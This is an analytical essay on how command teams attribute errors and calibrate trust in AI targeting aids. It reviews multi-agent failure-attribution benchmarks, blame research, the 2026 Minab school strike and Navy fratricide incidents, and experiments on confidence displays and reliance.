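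Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 model GLM-5.2 read each record all at once and named the right agent in 62.5% of 184 failures, but the right step in only 17.9%. When the same model mapped which steps used information from which earlier steps, flagged suspicious ones, and traced where each suspected error came from and what it affected, accuracy rose to 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps.

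*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also maps these links, then checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. In one failure, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. Knowing where each agent got its information is not enough to find such an error. On four sets of failures, adding these checks to the map raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

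Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a small model together with the software that runs it. On the hand-designed team's failures, the model identified the agent responsible more often than much larger models did, but in about seven cases out of ten it still failed to identify the step where the error occurred.

The failures in Who&When occurred naturally. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers created 12,326 failures by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so they knew the decisive step without asking annotators. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a set of 220 natural failures with complete logs and software that can be rerun.

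| Method from | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo, Long and Zhang | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo, Long and Zhang | Who&When, hand-designed team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Su and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed team | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, sample of text tasks | 85.4% | 80.3% |
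| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Su and colleagues | TraceElephant | 70.8% | 28.9% |

The rows use different models and test conditions, so small differences between them mean little. The figures for Who&When Pro are much higher, probably because its creators inserted errors into stretches of correct work, where they are easier to spot. A progress log in the data could also reveal the inserted error. Guo, Long and Zhang found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, the inserted step was the only one that differed from the log, and they removed the log before testing. Results on natural failures are the better guide to what a command team could expect.

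### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

Identifying the agent that made an error is easier than identifying the step where it happened, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. If four agents take ten steps each, a random guess names the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2.5% of the time. A method that picks the wrong step also still gets credit for naming the right agent if that agent took the step it picked.

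The step that causes a failure often looks normal too. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' numerical representations of the steps in failed runs and found that the decisive step was hard to distinguish from the others. An agent that misreads a figure may write just as fluently as one that reads it correctly, and the damage appears only when someone else uses the figure.

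Many methods get close to the step where the error was made without finding it. When GLM-5.2 only read the whole record, it came within three steps of the right one 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for Deng and colleagues' full method. An investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway gains little from the full method, but software that automatically corrects the step it identifies needs to find the exact step.

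People also disagree about which step to blame. When annotators first labelled TraceElephant's failures independently, they agreed more about the agent at fault than about the step (0.72 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that benchmarks with a single correct answer have made language models look worse at attribution than they are.

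The benchmarks Who&When and TraceElephant define the source of a failure differently. Suppose the classifier mislabels a tractor and the analyst responsible for checking the label approves it. Under Who&When's definition, the failure is attributed to the classifier, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Under TraceElephant's, it is attributed to the analyst, because the team could still have recovered until the analyst missed the mistake. A command team has to choose between these definitions before it can say whether an attribution is correct.

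Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that often gave up while the task was still possible. They replayed 596 failures from one model and could confirm in only 66 that a particular step had made success impossible. In the rest, the step labeled decisive was where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these failures, more often than any method they tested on those sets. Likewise, if a classifier misses a launcher in every frame of a long video, no single frame contains the decisive error.

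### The logs a command team would need

Investigators need to know what each member saw as well as what it reported. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its records contain only the agents' outputs. When they removed the inputs and the system description from TraceElephant's logs, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%.

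For the running example, a useful log would contain the original image, the classifier's software version, the label and confidence it produced, and the exact screen the analyst saw. It would also show whether the analyst answered before seeing the label. Every report would link to the image or label it was based on. The log would record who was responsible for checking what, which is needed to apply TraceElephant's definition of blame.

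Knowing the correct answer to a task helps trace an error even when the logs are complete. In Chen and colleagues' tests with complete logs, the method identified the step where the error occurred 30.3% of the time when it was given the correct answer and 26.1% of the time when it was not. A command team will often not have the correct answer.

Investigators can test a suspicion from a log by replaying the software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log cannot by itself separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a saved point partway through the run and edit the history the agent sees, for example by correcting an earlier mistake, while holding everything else fixed. Investigators then let the system continue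 and compare the result with what happens when the history is left alone.

Restoring the system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. A team should therefore first replay a run unchanged and check that it reproduces the original behaviour.

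In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred only from 30.3% to 33.3%. An investigator can use replay to confirm or reject a suspected step, but must first choose the right step to test.

Nobody can restore an analyst to an earlier state, and an analyst who looks at the image again may remember the first answer. The team can instead show the image to two new analysts, without the label or the earlier answers. In the example at the start, the chance of a bad image after a conflict was 16%. Assuming the new analysts have the same error rates and their errors are independent, that chance rises to 50% if they disagree with each other and falls to 9% if they agree.

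## How people and institutions assign blame

After finding the cause of an error, people still have to decide who deserves blame for it. If a classifier mislabelled a tractor, for example, they might blame the analyst who approved the label, the officer who gave the analyst ten seconds to check it, or the company that built the classifier. Their decision affects trust, because people tend to lose trust in whichever team member they blame, even if another member was the unreliable one.

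### Experiments on blame

Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds ran an early experiment on blame in 2006, after observing a delivery robot in a hospital. In *Who Should I Blame?*, they varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less of each to themselves and the other people involved. When the robot explained itself, people blamed one another less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame most when the robot was more autonomous.

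Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found a similar effect of autonomy in *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021). Their participants read about failures by human-robot teams, then divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. The human generally received the most. A robot without autonomy received almost as little as the surroundings, while an autonomous one received almost as much as the human. How an armed force describes its software may therefore affect whom the public blames when a strike goes wrong.

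In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly took over, so only the second made a mistake. In others, the first steered towards the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made mistakes.

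When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both a human and a machine made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues warn that juries could therefore be too lenient with manufacturers of faulty cars. An analyst who approves a classifier's wrong label for a tractor is in much the same position as the human driver when both drivers fail, so the analyst may well get more than a fair share of the blame.

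These results are compatible. People blame a machine more when it has more autonomy, but they still tend to blame the person more when both made a mistake.

Blame also depends on whether people see an agent as acting under orders, according to *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019). Participants judged a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to choose between launching a missile strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. For each agent, more than 80% said it should launch. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, and this difference was much smaller for the machines. The researchers attribute this to people seeing a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify a launch, and being less ready to see a machine that way. Many participants refused to judge the machines at all, with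 72% comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and only 51% about the drone.

Working with an AI can also change how responsible people feel. In a 2025 study by Salatino and colleagues, military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be harmed. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. An operator who uses AI may therefore feel less responsible for a strike while the public holds the operator more responsible than the machine.

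Apart from Kim and Hinds's experiment and the one with cadets, these studies asked participants to judge invented cases in which they knew what everyone had done. After a real strike, the first account people hear often comes from someone with a reason to blame someone else.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near a complex system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead, because the nearest human takes the blame.

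One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a control room light led operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, put the plane into a stall. In both cases the operators made real mistakes, but the designers had put them in a position where mistakes were likely.

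In the running example, the analyst is the obvious crumple zone, the person likely to be blamed for a failure they had little control over. If the classifier sends 400 images an hour, the analyst's approval is recorded on every one, but the decision to allow nine seconds per image may not appear in any log.

Case histories cannot show how often this happens, since Elish could choose cases that fit. Awad and colleagues' results are better evidence of a general tendency, although they cover only cases in which the person did make a mistake. Kim and Hinds found that blame can also shift from people to technology. This gives a commander who wants to avoid blame for a bad strike a reason to emphasise how autonomous the targeting software was.

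### Douer and Meyer's measure of human contribution

To judge whether an analyst is taking the blame for a system they barely control, it helps to know how much control they had. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to measure this in 2020, in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*. They use entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a result is. In a simple case,

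human responsibility = entropy of the outcome given the machine's output / entropy of the outcome.

The measure is 0 if the classifier's label always determines what happens, leaving the analyst nothing to decide, and 1 if the label doesn't help at all to predict what will happen.

If the classifier labels half of the images "launcher" and the analyst overrides the same share of both labels, the analyst scores 0.08 by overriding 1% of the classifier's decisions and 0.47 by overriding 10%. An analyst who ignored the images and tossed a coin would score 1, so the measure shows how much a person affects results, not whether the effect is good.

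Douer and Meyer applied the model to decisions about autonomous weapons. They found that the human contribution is often low, even when the person formally has a major role, and concluded that "human in the loop" policies are misleading. The model assumes that the abilities of the person and the machine are known and fixed, and it leaves out time pressure, which is often why an analyst cannot contribute.

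A low score does not in itself excuse an analyst. One who never opens the images scores 0, the same as one who cannot override the classifier. Douer and Meyer's model can help tell them apart, because it also gives the score a person would get by making the best use of their own abilities and the machine's. An analyst who should score 0.47 but scores 0.08 is relying too much on the classifier, while one who should score 0.08 is right to accept nearly all of its labels. The score is also an average over many images, whereas blame usually concerns one. An analyst who overrode 1% of labels could still have overridden the one that led to the strike.

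In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer had one person make decisions with an automated aid while another watched. The decision-makers tended to blame bad outcomes on the aid more than on their own limitations. The observers paid too little attention to the aid's capabilities when they judged the decision-maker's responsibility. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may likewise blame users who were right to trust the system, as happens in a moral crumple zone.

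### The case for holding commanders responsible

Commanders usually have more control than Elish's pilots or plant operators. They decide how many targets to strike on the first day, how many people check them, and whether to use a system at all. These decisions can greatly affect how often wrong labels get through, even if a commander has little influence on each label.

Philosophers disagree about whether a commander can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that once nobody can predict or control the weapon's choices, it would be unfair to hold the commander or anyone else responsible. Johannes Himmelreich replied in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders do have control over whether such weapons cause harm, and that being in command can itself make a person responsible. Sparrow's argument is weaker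 for the teams in the running example because people still approve each strike.

If commanders can avoid blame by pointing to the software, they have less reason to pay for checks. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, argues that nobody can delegate legal responsibility for verifying a target to an algorithm, and that a human, such as a targeting officer, military lawyer or commander, must remain accountable when a strike is approved.

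The person who approves the strike may be the crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just Security points out that the lawyer's review would not have caught the mistake at Minab if it relied on the same outdated data as everyone else's. Holding the approver accountable makes sense only if they have the time, evidence and authority to refuse.

### The Minab school strike

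On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media first reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, but the county prosecutor later lowered the total to 156.

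The school was on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy base and had once been part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

Three US organisations had a part in checking such a target. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied data that labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. As of March, investigators did not know why nobody had updated the data.

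In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### What the Pentagon has published about Minab

The findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the missile strike on an Iranian school were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon opened the formal inquiry in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). Central Command received the findings in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was because failures going back years needed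 further investigation. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), members of Congress demanded the full, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat.

According to Airwars, officials had publicly acknowledged as of June only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in early July the government had still not directly accepted blame. All other reported findings from the investigation come from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists and may have had reasons to protect their own part of the chain.

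President Trump first said publicly that Iran was responsible. The public evidence contradicts this. Munitions experts found the missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. Trump later said he would accept the inquiry's findings.

### Competing explanations for the strike

The outdated database is an incomplete explanation but the best supported one, because outsiders can compare the label with satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an LA Times investigation into how the label survived. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which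 dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they were from about 2019, after the fence had gone up, so even they should have shown anyone who looked closely that the building was no longer part of the base.

CNN's sources, as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), put more of the blame on people. Three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the software used to develop targets contained alerts about it. If this is right, the team was warned that its data was old. But that is not the same as being warned that the building was a school, and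 there is no public evidence that anyone who approved the strike knew it was one.

This difference matters legally. Just Security considers a war crimes case unlikely to succeed without proof of intent. It also considers command responsibility unlikely to apply unless commanders had a specific warning about the mislabelled building, and the reported alerts may have been too general. Dereliction of duty under US military law is a more realistic charge because it requires only that a person knew or should have known of a duty and neglected it. But it applies only to uniformed personnel, so it could not cover a civilian analyst or a software company's staff.

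Others judge the strike more harshly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Heise online (2026) reports that by September the UN regarded the strike as a war crime.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as a common human error in war. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found excessive reliance on Palantir's Maven system, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

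Other outlets quickly repeated Bloomberg's story. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* present AI as the main cause in their headlines, but their summaries describe it only as a contributing factor. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so a reader who saw both would still have only one source.

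The March and September accounts do not necessarily conflict. If Maven copied the DIA's label correctly and an officer assumed someone had checked it because it appeared on the screen, the software would have worked as designed and the mistake would have been human, but the officer would still have relied on the software too much. Just Security suggests that AI tools could have made an old error look like fresh analysis. The standard format of the report about the Chinese ship may have had the same effect.

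Nobody has published the records needed to confirm this, which would show what Maven displayed about the building, whether it included the age of the data, and what the officers did next. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, which fits all of these accounts except a malfunction.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and software without faults can still be a poor choice for a task or encourage people to check too little. Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven at the time, has not denied a role. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any,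 Claude had played in the strike. If a developer cannot find out whether the military used its model, it cannot learn from the result.

Most of these explanations could be true together. An up-to-date database, a note that reached the right desk, an officer who acted on the alerts, or a second look at the images might each have prevented the strike. People who disagree about the cause are often disagreeing about which failure mattered most, or which organisation should have to change.

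### The USS Gettysburg

The US Navy published its findings about one of its own mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships there. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at another American jet, which escaped.

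The Navy released the report in December 2025. Investigators cited problems with the systems that help a crew tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They also concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available. They criticised the crew for not challenging the decision forcefully enough, and found that the cruiser had had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group.

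The investigators' report describes both the equipment's failures and the captain's mistake, and does not use either to excuse the other. This makes it a useful counterexample both to scapegoating the machine and to treating the human as a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for faulty equipment.

The two incidents also differ in how easily a crew could have noticed the problem. A crew that can see its identification system is degraded can trust it less during the mission and demand more evidence before firing. An old label in a database looks the same as a new one unless the software displays its age, so someone has to go looking for the problem.

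The human mistake also predates modern AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In that case they should have trusted their instruments more.

### Different causes, different repairs

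As the table shows, each explanation of the Minab strike implies a different fix and a change in trust in a different member of the chain. The last two columns are inferences from the explanations, not recommendations by the people who gave them.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Repair it suggests | Change in trust it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated target database | Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry, in The New York Times | Recheck old entries and display their age | Less trust in old entries, but not in recent ones |
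| A note in an unconnected tool | LA Times, summarised by The Decoder | Connect the tool to the database | Less trust that no warning means no problem; no loss of trust in the analyst |
| Ignored warnings | Three sources of CNN, in The New Arab | Block a strike until a named person has dealt with the warning | Less trust in approvals made under time pressure |
| Human error, not new technology | Officials in March, in The New York Times | Training, staffing and clearer duties | Less trust in human verification; no change for the AI |
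| Over-reliance on AI | Unreleased review, as reported by Bloomberg | More time and people for checking what Maven displays | Less trust in Maven as proof that a target is current |
| No fault in the software | Palantir | None to the software | No change for the software |

People should adjust their trust as specifically as the explanation for an error allows. Suppose 1% of buildings in the database change use each year and nobody updates the entries. After one year 1% of the entries are wrong, and after ten years nearly 10% are. If half the entries are one year old and half are ten, about 5% are wrong. A commander who heard about Minab and distrusted every entry equally would doubt the new ones too much and probably still trust the old ones too much.

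Similarly, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images, which the widely quoted 60% figure describes, is little guide to whether a label it imported from another database is current. A perfect object detector could detect the building in Minab without revealing that it was now a school, unless somebody had designed it to look for playgrounds.

The wrong explanation can also lead to a fix that doesn't work. Some targeting experts told the LA Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for people to review. That would help if the main problem was that the 2019 note never reached anyone. It would not help if officers received alerts and ignored them, because they could ignore the new ones too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence,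 and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. On that view, even with better software, too few people would be able to judge its output.

The proposed repairs partly reflect who is offering them. Palantir has begun to promote its work on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). In July, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A month later, the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Restoring staff makes sense if there were too few people to question targets, while another software tool makes sense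 if those people lacked information.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine makes the decision is a smaller risk than failing to check the result afterwards. Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The secrecy around Minab creates a similar problem for everyone outside the investigation. An analyst who uses Maven at another command cannot know from the public record whether to distrust the software, the database behind it or the colleagues who approved the target.

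## Ways to correct too much or too little trust

Some analysts trust a classifier too much on every image, while others trust it about the right amount overall but accept incorrect labels. These problems need different remedies. Telling analysts that a classifier is right 80% of the time may correct their overall level of trust, but it doesn't help them find the 20 wrong labels in a batch of 100.

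Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyzed earlier experiments to measure how much people lowered their scores by accepting an AI's answers too often or too rarely, and how much by accepting them on the wrong cases. They calculated the best score people could have reached by choosing between their own answer and the AI's on every case. They then calculated the best score for someone who accepted the AI's answer as often as the participants did, but only on the cases where it was most likely to help. In one experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had caused over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Accepting its answers on the wrong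 questions lowered their scores far more.

### Outcome feedback

Telling people whether each answer was right gives them the record of successes and failures that the Beta model uses. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of feedback in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some learned the true outcome after each couple, and some saw which factors had influenced the AI's prediction.

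People who received feedback moved their predictions further towards the AI's, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Explanations had a smaller effect that was not consistent between the two experiments. Accuracy improved less than reliance did. The AI's predictions cut people's average error by 14.6% without feedback or explanations, and by 18.5% with feedback. In one experiment, feedback had no clear effect on accuracy.

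Feedback can also make people overreact. After a single case in which following the AI left them further from the truth than their first guess, people relied on it less for the next couple of guesses and made larger errors, because the AI was more accurate than they were on average.

A command team usually gets feedback on a biased sample. In the earlier road example, the classifier is right on 94.9% of images. If patrols check only the 67 objects it labels "launcher", the analyst will see it fail 73% of the time and never learn about the two launchers it missed. Random checks of "no launcher" labels would correct this bias, but a patrol would have to visit about 470 of those objects, on average, to find each missed launcher. Known-answer checks, which use planted images whose correct labels are known, take less work, but they are useful only if those images resemble the ones the classifier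 misses.

### Stated accuracy and confidence displays

Software can also tell people how reliable an AI is, either overall or on the current case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches with 272 people, who judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of the cases. One group had no AI, a second saw only the AI's answers, and a third also saw its overall accuracy. A fourth saw its confidence in each answer. The fifth saw its overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar people, which the researchers estimated with a second model trained on the AI's mistakes. After each case, everyone learned whether they had been right.

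The table shows people's accuracy and their odds of accepting the AI's answer, relative to the group that saw only the answers. Odds of 2 mean that the ratio of acceptances to rejections was twice that group's.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | People's accuracy | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer with high confidence | Odds of accepting a wrong answer with low confidence |
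|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

People without an AI were right 78.0% of the time. Stating the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, although the increases for wrong answers could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence helped people reject its wrong answers when it was unsure, but nearly tripled the odds that they would accept a wrong answer when it was confident. Someone who would otherwise accept 80% of such answers would accept about 92%. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases may have done less harm than showing its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

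The researchers chose the cases so that the AI had high confidence in half of its mistakes and low confidence in the other half. The confidence display's good and bad effects on wrong answers therefore roughly cancelled out, and the improvement came from people accepting more right answers. Results would be worse with a classifier that was confident in most of its mistakes. A confidence display would probably have done harm with the Air Force's badly overconfident targeting AI, described earlier.

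### An image classifier whose confidence did not raise trust

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, used a task closer to the analyst's. Seventy-four people, mostly university students, checked a classifier's labels for 160 photographs of animals, vehicles, food and other everyday subjects. Half the labels were wrong, and the researchers had cropped and blurred half the photographs. Everyone used four versions of the screen. One left out the classifier's confidence, one showed it by colouring the label red, yellow or green, one gave it as a percentage, and one had a bar chart of the five most likely labels.

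Average trust was 44.7 out of 100 without any confidence information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust depended much more on whether the label looked right. On clear photographs, trust averaged 72 when the label was correct and 24 when it was wrong. On blurred photographs, where the label was harder to judge, the averages were 51 and 36.

The classifier was right only half the time and average trust was already close to 50, so the lack of an increase in trust was not in itself a failure. More seriously, the displays did not help people tell right labels from wrong ones, even on blurred photographs, where they most needed help. Half the participants still preferred the bar chart, and only 7% preferred the screen without confidence information. A later thesis from the same university, *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence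 systems* (2023), also tested a cue that showed how the classifier had reached its decision. Users reported understanding the classifier better, but the results were inconclusive.

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, suspected that the problem was the confidence values Ingram and colleagues had used. Each value was the probability that the classifier gave its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. Warmsley and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict whether each label was correct. They compared two classifiers, each right 80% of the time, one with the usual confidence values and one with the learned ones. When confidence was low, the classifier asked for help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

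In the first round, eight people worked with both classifiers, on 50 images each, and reported about 34% more trust in the one with learned confidence. With that classifier, they let through an average of 2.4 of its roughly ten mistakes, compared with 4.8 for the other, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4. Team accuracy was 95% with learned confidence and 90% with the other classifier. In the second round, with eight participants, the software predicted each person's trust to decide when to ask for help, and the increase in trust was about 52%.

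These results suggest that better confidence values can help people decide when to step in. However, the learned values also determined when the classifier asked for help, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of displaying the values from the effect of the requests. The photographs clearly showed familiar objects, so participants could usually see the right answer for themselves, which an analyst looking at a shape under a tarpaulin often can't do.

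The higher trust also needs careful interpretation because both classifiers were equally accurate. If people were rating the share of labels they expected to be correct, their trust should have been the same for both. Higher trust could be reasonable if they were rating how safe it was to leave the classifier alone, because a classifier that prompts them for help when it is likely to be wrong needs less watching.

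The first-round rule for requesting help could cause problems in a busy command centre. The confidence threshold started at 50% and fell by five points whenever the person ignored a request. If an analyst was too busy to answer ten requests in a row, the threshold would fall to zero and the classifier would stop requesting help.

### Comparing the human's chances with the AI's

Even a perfect confidence display shows only the classifier's chance of being right, and an analyst also needs to know their own. For example, if the classifier has a 65% chance of being right about a foggy image and the analyst has a 55% chance, the analyst should accept its label. If the classifier is 85% confident about a clear image but the analyst has a 95% chance of being right, the analyst should reject the label.

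Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built software to estimate how likely a participant and an AI each were to be right about a given case. Each participant first predicted 20 people's incomes without help. The software inferred the rules that the participant seemed to be using, such as a link between education and income, and let the participant correct them. For each new case, it found similar people whose incomes were known and calculated how often the participant's rules predicted those incomes correctly. It then compared that rate with the AI's confidence.

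The researchers tested three ways of using this comparison in a study of 289 people, which also included an ordinary confidence display and a group without AI. The first showed people their own and the AI's chances of being right. The second made people answer before seeing the AI's advice whenever the software expected them to do better than the AI. The third showed only an explanation of the AI's reasoning in those cases, without its answer.

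| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% |
| People alone | 72.1% |
| AI's confidence displayed | 72.0% |
| Both chances displayed | 75.8% |
| Person answers first when likely to do better | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden when the person is likely to do better | 75.4% |

With the confidence display, people accepted more of the AI's right answers but also more of its wrong ones, so they did no better than people working alone. The three new versions helped mainly by getting people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers. People were clearly more accurate than with the confidence display only when they used the version in which they sometimes answered first (p = 0.027). The evidence that the other two versions improved accuracy was weaker (p = 0.078 for each).

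Hiding the AI's answer could also lead to more mistakes than showing it, when the AI was right but the software had estimated that the person had a better chance of being right. Fourteen of the 59 people who saw both chances doubted the estimate of their own ability, and one called it "just a guess". Such estimates require many similar cases with known answers, so the software could not estimate how well the analyst or the classifier would do with a new type of camouflage.

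### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An analyst who records an answer before seeing the classifier's label can't copy it, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

It is less clear that answering first makes the final decision more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict rearrest, showing some an algorithm's prediction straight away and others only after they had made their own. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, so one group may have used the advice better than the other despite their similar accuracy.

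People can also become attached to their first answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, most people who had to answer first kept their answer even when the AI disagreed. Keeping their answer helped because the software required people to answer first only when it predicted they would do better than the AI. If analysts had to answer first on every image, some would probably reject good corrections.

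A team can avoid part of this problem by treating the analyst's recorded answer as separate evidence, without making the analyst choose between it and the classifier's answer. If the classifier is right on 90% of images and the analyst on 80%, an analyst who always kept their own answer would lower the team's accuracy to 80%. But if their errors are independent, the two recorded answers conflict on 26% of images, and the team can review those again.

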